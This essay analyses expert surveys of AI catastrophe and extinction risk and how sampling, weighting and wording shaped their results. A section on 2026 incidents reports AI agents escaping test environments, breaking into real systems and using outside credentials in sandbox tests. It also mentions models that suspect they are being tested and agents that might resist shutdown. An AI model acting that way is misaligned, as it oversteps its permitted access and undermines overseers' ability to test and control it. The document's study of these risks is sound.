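Another group of experts gave much higher figures for a shorter period. In late 2025, 272 of them took part in a Delphi study that MIT Sloan researchers helped run. Participants in such a study can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts considered 24 categories of risk and thought that five were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, even with practical countermeasures. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, said that people would regard such risks as intolerable in aviation or nuclear power.

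For roughly the same period, the expert panel gave at most 1%. Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions, because the Delphi study also counted financial and societal harm, such as an authoritarian takeover. If each of the five risks had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one occurring would range from 10% with complete overlap to about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with independence. Whether a catastrophe has occurred should be known around the end of 2030, provided that people can agree on what counts as one.

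### Eighteen years without a catastrophe

AI has caused nothing like the disasters in the table since 2008. This tells us very little about whether the estimates were right. Suppose that the 5% risk of extinction in the 2008 poll falls evenly on the 92 years to 2100. The part that falls before 2026 is

5% × 18 / 92 ≈ 0.98%

A person with this forecast gave a 99.02% chance to what happened, and a person who thought the risk was practically zero gave it 100%. The evidence favours the second person by a factor of

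1 / 0.9902 ≈ 1.01

Anyone who had considered both views equally likely should now put 50.2% on the near-zero view and 49.8% on the other.

The remaining risk falls from 5% to about 4.1%, but only because less of the century is left. The risk per year stays at about 0.05%.

Even this tiny factor may be too large. Superintelligent AI did not exist in 2008, so few respondents can have thought the danger was the same every year:

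| When the 5% risk falls | Part before 2026 | Factor in favour of near-zero risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 2008 to 2100 | 0.98% | 1.010 |
| Rising steadily from zero in 2008 | 0.19% | 1.002 |
| Only after human-level AI arrives in 2040 | 0% | 1.000 |

In the last case, the eighteen years are no evidence at all, because both forecasters were certain that nothing would happen before 2040.

The same problem makes far more extreme forecasts hard to test. Someone in 2008 who was 99% sure that AI would kill everyone before 2100, with the same risk each year, would have given humanity a 0.01^(18/92), or about 41%, chance of surviving to 2026. Survival to 2026 therefore favors a forecast of no risk over this one by a factor of only about 2.5.

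Forecasts of smaller harms with earlier deadlines are easier to test. Taken at face value, the panel's forecast gives a 15% probability of a major AI-driven harm event by 2031. Five years without one would favour a near-zero forecast over the panel's by a factor of about 1.18. That would be weak evidence, directly relevant only to smaller disasters, but it would shift the odds more than the past eighteen years have for extinction.

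### The break-ins of 2026

The outcome itself is so uninformative that the behaviour of current AI systems matters more. In 2026, AI models entered real computer systems during tests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its development of new models.

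Anthropic described four break-ins by its models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

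These incidents fit a long-standing worry that a capable AI will treat a safeguard as one more obstacle to its task. But Anthropic's models were taking part in hacking tests, and human error gave them access to real targets. Someone who expects AI to go well could also have predicted such accidents.

How much an estimate should change depends on how much more likely the incidents were in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If they were twice as likely, a 5% estimate should rise to about 9.5%, and a 0.1% estimate to about 0.2%. The factor of two is a guess, but a much larger one would be hard to defend, since careless security and software that goes beyond its instructions could produce the same incidents in a world that never comes near extinction.

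Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a more serious possibility, in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. The tournament organisers' later group of sceptics said that a similar ability would raise their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe about tenfold. Agents with that ability would have to support themselves and resist being shut down, as well as break into websites.

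Developers' own assessments are more reassuring. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

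A low risk rating for one model is also weak evidence about its successors. Someone could accept Anthropic's rating and still estimate a 5% risk by 2100, because nearly all of that risk would come from systems that nobody has built yet. The absence of mass harm so far is weak evidence about future systems for the same reason.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which gave no probabilities but warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research.

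Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe reached a much larger audience in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports his complaint that the industry had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. His resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026), and many readers learned for the first time that AI researchers discuss a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe.

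Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

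These people's warnings deserve attention because they see more of the technology than outsiders do and many have a financial interest in its success. But their views aren't independent. They read one another's work, and Christiano was writing about AI safety with the future founder of Anthropic as early as 2016. Their estimates weren't unusual either, since about four in ten researchers in 2023 had already given an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. The claim that the danger is close seems new, and it matters more than another 10% estimate because it may soon be possible to check.

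Some critics doubt the companies' motives or the practicality of a slowdown. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that experts questioned the idea and that critics in China called it a "Cold War tactic". A call for restraint could help companies that are already ahead, which is a reason to examine their proposals carefully but doesn't reduce the danger.

Many low estimates assume that people will react to warning signs before a disaster becomes enormous, so the political response is also evidence. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, describes a struggle to turn the warnings into action. The US Treasury answered "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* argues that competition between companies could make a slowdown unlikely. Optimists will need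 another reason for their low estimates if governments continue to hold back after more serious incidents.

### Researchers who object to the question

Some AI researchers think that surveys make extinction seem a bigger concern than it is. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that AI Impacts told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion, and would prefer a careful analysis of particular risks and of policies to reduce them.

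Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. His complaint is reasonable because respondents who imagine different mechanisms are estimating different things. But a question about a single mechanism would leave out the risk from all the others.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. Most did not mention an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something that is already happening. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread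 of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the eleven scenarios.

### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that none of the usual ways to justify a probability works for this risk. Besides the problem of choosing a reference class, forecasters have no theory that predicts what advanced AI will do in the way that physics predicts an asteroid's path. They have to rely on their own judgement, and a good record on elections or wars doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% risk.

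Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that it can't do so with a probability based on contested intuitions. They prefer policies that are useful whether the risk is large or negligible.

The surveys largely support the doubts about their reliability. Estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction before 2100 differ by a factor of 13 between the 2008 poll and the superforecasters, and accuracy on short-range questions did not predict which tournament participants were more worried. Some people who take the danger seriously also admit that they lack the tools to measure it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems began to design better successors.

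One reply is that a government can't avoid the judgement by refusing to write down a number. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cost a million lives, because new medicines would arrive later, but would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth of its size. With eight billion people alive, the expected benefits would be:

| Risk of extinction without the delay | Expected lives saved by the delay |
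|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80,000 |
| 0.125% | 1 million |
| 0.38% | about 3 million |
| 3% | 24 million |

In this hypothetical case, a government that cares only about the expected number of lives saved should accept the delay if the risk is above 0.125%. The superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of eight, but both are high enough to favour the delay. A government that rejected it would be acting as if the risk were lower than either group thinks, even if it never stated an estimate.

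Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably answer that the example depends on other invented numbers. If the delay reduced the risk by only a hundredth of its size, the superforecasters' estimate would no longer justify the delay. Calculations like this can also support almost any sacrifice to prevent an imaginary disaster, if the disaster is large enough.

Ezra Karger defends the estimates more modestly, arguing that a shared set helps people find out where they disagree. "A small risk" might mean 0.01% to one official and 5% to another, and they could argue without noticing the difference. The estimates don't have to be accurate to help in this way. Beard and colleagues add that governments still have to choose between competing priorities, even when they can't test the probabilities.

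The argument that nobody can justify an estimate of 5% also applies to an estimate of 0.001%, and the lack of a good estimate is not evidence of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that it is dangerous to feed a survey's median straight into a cost-benefit calculation, but their argument gives no reason to plan as if the risk were zero.

Comparisons between estimates made by the same people may be more useful than the estimates themselves. The expert panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid AI progress and 2% with slow progress. If the experts overstated both risks tenfold, the true figures would be 1% and 0.2%, and a catastrophe would still be five times as likely with rapid progress.

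## Who answered and how wording moved the probabilities

The probability a survey reports depends on who chose to answer, how the organisers combined the answers, and how they phrased the question. Some of these effects changed the Oxford surveys' results by only a few percentage points, but in one later experiment, different wording changed the estimate by a factor of 750,000.

### People who came to the institute's own events

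Sandberg and Bostrom gave out the 2008 questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophes that their institute had organised, so only people who had chosen to attend could answer. Nobody gave the same questionnaire to another group at the time, so there is no way to measure how much this affected the results.

The 2012–2013 survey allows a rough estimate of how much the choice of respondents affected the probabilities. Two of its four groups came from events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Most people in the other two groups, Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, had probably never heard of either man. Weighted by the number of answers, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 22% in the conference groups and 7% in the other two.

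Part of this gap may reflect knowledge rather than bias, since people who attend such conferences have often thought about the subject for longer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 9% among researchers who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

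But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. Field's study has the same weakness as the Oxford surveys, because most of the safety researchers in its sample came from the fellowship programme that hosted it.

(A table by Grace and colleagues has 71% of those who had thought more giving an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%. That must be an error, because another of their tables puts the same group's median at 5%.)

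### How much each group counted

The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the answers in the 2012–2013 survey but only 20% of the people invited. Other ways of weighting the groups give lower figures for bad outcomes:

| Weighting | "Extremely bad" | Both bad outcomes together |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 18% | 31% |
| All four groups equally | 14% | 28% |
| By number of people invited | 12% | 25% |
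| By number of answers, without the AGI group | 12% | 27% |

The "one in three" in Müller and Bostrom's abstract could therefore just as well have been "one in four". The dates also depend on which groups are counted. The pooled date for a 50% chance of HLMI is 2040, but the other three groups put it at 2048 to 2050. The four groups' median probabilities of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI average 64%, compared with a pooled median of 75%.

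None of these weightings is the correct one, because no real population of AI experts consists of these four groups in known proportions. Weighting by invitations also makes the answers of 26 Greek researchers count for almost half of the result. The survey's best defence is that Müller and Bostrom printed every group's results, so readers don't have to rely on the pooled ones.

Müller and Bostrom also counted people who belonged to several groups once in each group. This has little effect on the pooled results. If ten people appeared twice and gave catastrophe an average probability of 24%, removing the duplicates would lower the pooled mean only from 18% to 17.6%. The Greek group's results are a little more prone to error, because Müller and Bostrom couldn't see which members of its mailing list had replied. Someone who had already answered as a participant in the Thessaloniki conference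 might have answered again, or ignored the second request and been left out of the Greek results.

### People who refused

Hubert Dreyfus called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. He thought that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". If many sceptics declined to take part for this reason, the survey's dates are too early as a summary of expert opinion. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their averages, so the published dates would have been the same even if Dreyfus had answered "never".

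To find out what the silent people thought, they picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. Müller and Bostrom reported only how far these replies lay from each group's averages, but one can work backwards to the dates:

| Late replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
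| One person from the philosophy conference | 2031 | 2083 or 2103 | about 2247 |
| Two most-cited authors, on average | 2015 | 2025 | 2030 |

(The differences from the mean and from the median imply two different 50% dates for the first person, so one of the published figures is probably a misprint.)

Müller and Bostrom reported no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was very small. The two most-cited authors were far more optimistic than their group. But 25 of the 28 still hadn't answered, and people who give in to a personal email are probably not the ones who object most to the survey.

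The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who complained that Bostrom relied on surveys like this one, ran his own poll in 2016. He asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a group of distinguished researchers, when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people (41%) answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

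For the most part, these results do not refute Bostrom's. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review, recounts his argument that they do. The pooled medians from 2012–2013 put HLMI at 2040 and an even chance of superintelligence about 19 years later, so a respondent with those views would also have chosen "more than 25 years", which covered any date from 2042 onward. The quarter who chose "never" are better evidence that the Oxford survey had missed some sceptics.

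### What the later surveys did about it

Katja Grace, who led the later surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*. In 2023, her team wrote to every author it could reach from six leading venues and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate substantially, and sent at least four reminders. The response rate was only 15%, but an analysis of 199 other surveys suggests that about 10% is normal for surveys that send so many invitations.

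Some people could still have left because of the questions they saw. Of the 3,270 who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

Grace's best evidence that campaigners did not raise the median comes from researchers who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Someone who has barely considered the subject is unlikely to take a survey to spread alarm. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about these effects. Even if all of them were campaigners who gave the highest answers in the survey, the median without them would still be 5%, because 58% of all respondents gave at least that much.

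This means a few campaigners can't have produced the median, but the 15% of researchers who answered could still differ modestly from the 85% who didn't. If fewer than about 49% of those who didn't answer would have given a probability of at least 5%, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. It might then be 2% or 3%, and the median in the 2019 survey of similar researchers was 2%.

The team also looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that busy people ignore survey emails, as she had, and that she expected the survey to attract more junior people and those keen to be heard.

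However, seniority seems to have made little difference. Among respondents with more than 1,000 citations, 59% put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher, almost the same share as in the whole sample. Among those with at least 20 years in their field, the share was 48%. Mitchell's other complaint, that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics, is harder to answer, because researchers who publish there may worry about quite different things.

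### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, received an invitation in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He objected to the assumption that HLMI would eventually exist and complained that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

AI Impacts has a good answer to the objection that one question assumed HLMI. Every respondent also got one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment that didn't assume it. The medians for those questions were 5% or 10%, so the assumption didn't create the result. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction.

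The complaint about perspective is partly right. Asking directly about extinction suggests that it is worth asking about, and a respondent who finds the idea silly may still feel that answering zero looks careless. The University College London survey avoided this by letting researchers name their biggest worry in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3% prioritised existential risks. But an open question can't produce a probability, and that survey also has a non-response problem, since its response rate was 4% by Grace's account.

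Dietterich is also an example of someone whose opinions kept him out of the results. In 2024, AI Impacts gave invitees a link where they could explain why they were declining. Twelve did, and two gave reasons like his, such as fearing that the survey would draw attention to distant risks at the expense of present ones. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of invitations are far too few to estimate how often people decline for such reasons.

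### Percentages and odds

The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament found the largest known effect of wording. They asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, they showed respondents ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then asked respondents to complete the phrase "1 in X".

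| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The organisers introduced the odds format and the examples together, so the examples may have mattered more than the format. A list that runs down to 1 in 10 million can make answers that small seem normal, much as a percentage box can encourage whole numbers from 0 to 100. Separating the two effects would take two more groups, one giving odds without examples and one giving percentages after seeing the examples.

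The second answer, 1 in 15 million, is almost certainly too low, so it may not show what people really believe once they understand small numbers. The tournament's superforecasters and experts, who disagreed sharply about AI, both put the probability of extinction from causes such as asteroids alone at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times as high.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general reason to distrust such tiny probabilities. A calculation is only as reliable as the argument behind it, and the chance of a flaw in the argument may be much larger than the calculated risk. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that extinction this century is impossible, but thinks the risk would be 1% if that belief were mistaken. The total risk is then

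0.1% × 1% = 0.001%

or 1 in 100,000, which is 150 times the median from the follow-up survey.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers, and Grace doubts that it would have the same effect on them. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to answer 5%. Many others gave 10% or more, and they can't all have meant something tiny. These are good arguments against a 750,000-fold error, but not against a tenfold one, where someone who answered 5% believed the risk was 0.5%.

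The wording hardly changed AI's share of the total risk. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first version and 50% in the second. Respondents apparently compared AI with other dangers fairly consistently, even though their estimates of the size of those dangers were nearly meaningless.

Smaller changes in wording can also produce contradictory estimates. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that advances in AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median was 5%. When it asked others for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, the median was 10%, although the second event is part of the first and can't be more likely. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine.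 Tim van Erven had complained that the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, but this result suggests that more specific questions might have raised the estimates.

### Round numbers, blanks and averages

Müller and Bostrom's form accepted only whole percentages, so a respondent who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.2% had to enter 0% or 1%. This rounding hardly affects a mean of 18%, but the survey could not have recorded an estimate like the superforecasters' 0.38%.

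Round answers also make the median less sensitive to changes in opinion. In 2023, the 45th and 50th percentiles for an extremely bad outcome were both 5%, so one in twenty respondents could have moved from above 5% to below it without changing the median. The median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of stable opinions than it looks.

Blank answers are a bigger problem for the 2008 poll, where some may have meant "zero". If more than half the respondents left the AI question blank for that reason, the true median was zero. In the 2023 survey, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and nobody could skip the one about HLMI's long-run effects.

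The 2022 survey was less complete. Only 73% of its respondents finished, and 559 of 738 answered the question about long-run effects. The missing answers may account for some of the fall in the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Even if everyone who didn't answer in 2022 would have said zero, that year's mean would have been about 10.6%, so missing answers could explain at most about two-thirds of the fall.

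The choice between means and medians makes even more difference. The mean was 2.8 times the median in 2022 and 1.8 times in 2023. If the 2012–2013 answers had a similar shape, the median would be roughly 6% to 10% where the mean was 18%, and about 3% or 4% for the most-cited authors. These are guesses, because nobody has published the medians, but they suggest that much of the apparent contrast with the later 5% comes from comparing a mean with a median.

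### The panel's three scenarios

In late 2025, a dispute arose over the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then asked experts what percentage of the panellists would, in 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance.

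In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no separate option, and the label "slow" might have raised their expectations. One of the report's authors replied that the phrase "best matching" covered anything slower and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

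Bouchard's argument about software is weaker now that AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day. The argument about household robots is still unresolved. The general point about anchoring is sound, but measuring the size of the effect would require giving another group different scenarios.

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, explained a second problem that Bouchard had also noticed. A forecast of how many people will vote for something isn't the probability that it will happen. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The expert's best forecast of the vote is

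0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Under the same assumptions, an expert who forecast that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. If just 5% of the panel would wrongly choose "rapid", the same forecast would imply a chance of about 21%. The published figure is compatible with either belief, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

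The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, arguing that a vote in 2030 can be scored, while a direct question about "rapid progress" might end in an argument over what counts. It noted that the report's main findings also rested on other evidence. Asking for both numbers, as titotal suggested, would have revealed the experts' beliefs and still allowed scoring.

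The error doesn't affect the panel's 2026 estimates of how likely a catastrophe is under slow and rapid progress, because those don't depend on any vote. But the vote shares aren't a sound basis for combining those estimates into a single probability.

### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons between groups that answered the same questions are the most reliable. In the tournament, superforecasters and AI experts had the same definitions, deadlines and rewards, so wording can't easily explain why the experts' median for extinction by AI was eight times the superforecasters'. The gap could still be specific to the thirty or so experts who took part, and not true of AI experts in general. The difference between the conference-goers and the other researchers in 2012–2013 is also reliable as a description of those groups, though the other researchers gave only 55 answers.

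The strongest comparison over time is between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, because the questions were nearly identical and adding new venues hardly changed the answers. The 13-year shift in the predicted date for HLMI is therefore very likely a real change of opinion. It is less certain that the fall in the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes is also a real change, because some answers from 2022 are missing.

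Changes since the Oxford surveys are much harder to establish. The 2008 poll and the tournament both asked about extinction by AI before 2100, but the difference between the poll's 5% and the tournament experts' 3% is too small to interpret when nobody knows how many people answered in 2008 or left the question blank. The superforecasters' 0.38%, a thirteenth of the 2008 figure, is harder to dismiss. But the 2008 respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, while the superforecasters were selected for their accuracy, so the difference can't show that opinion changed between 2008 and 2022.

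The most clearly invalid comparison is between the 18% from 2012–2013 and the 5% from the 2008 poll or the later surveys. A change in the type of average and the large AGI group could explain most of the gap, even if nobody changed their mind. HLMI dates from the Oxford and AI Impacts surveys can be compared only after allowing for the different definitions and question formats, and even then only to within about a decade.
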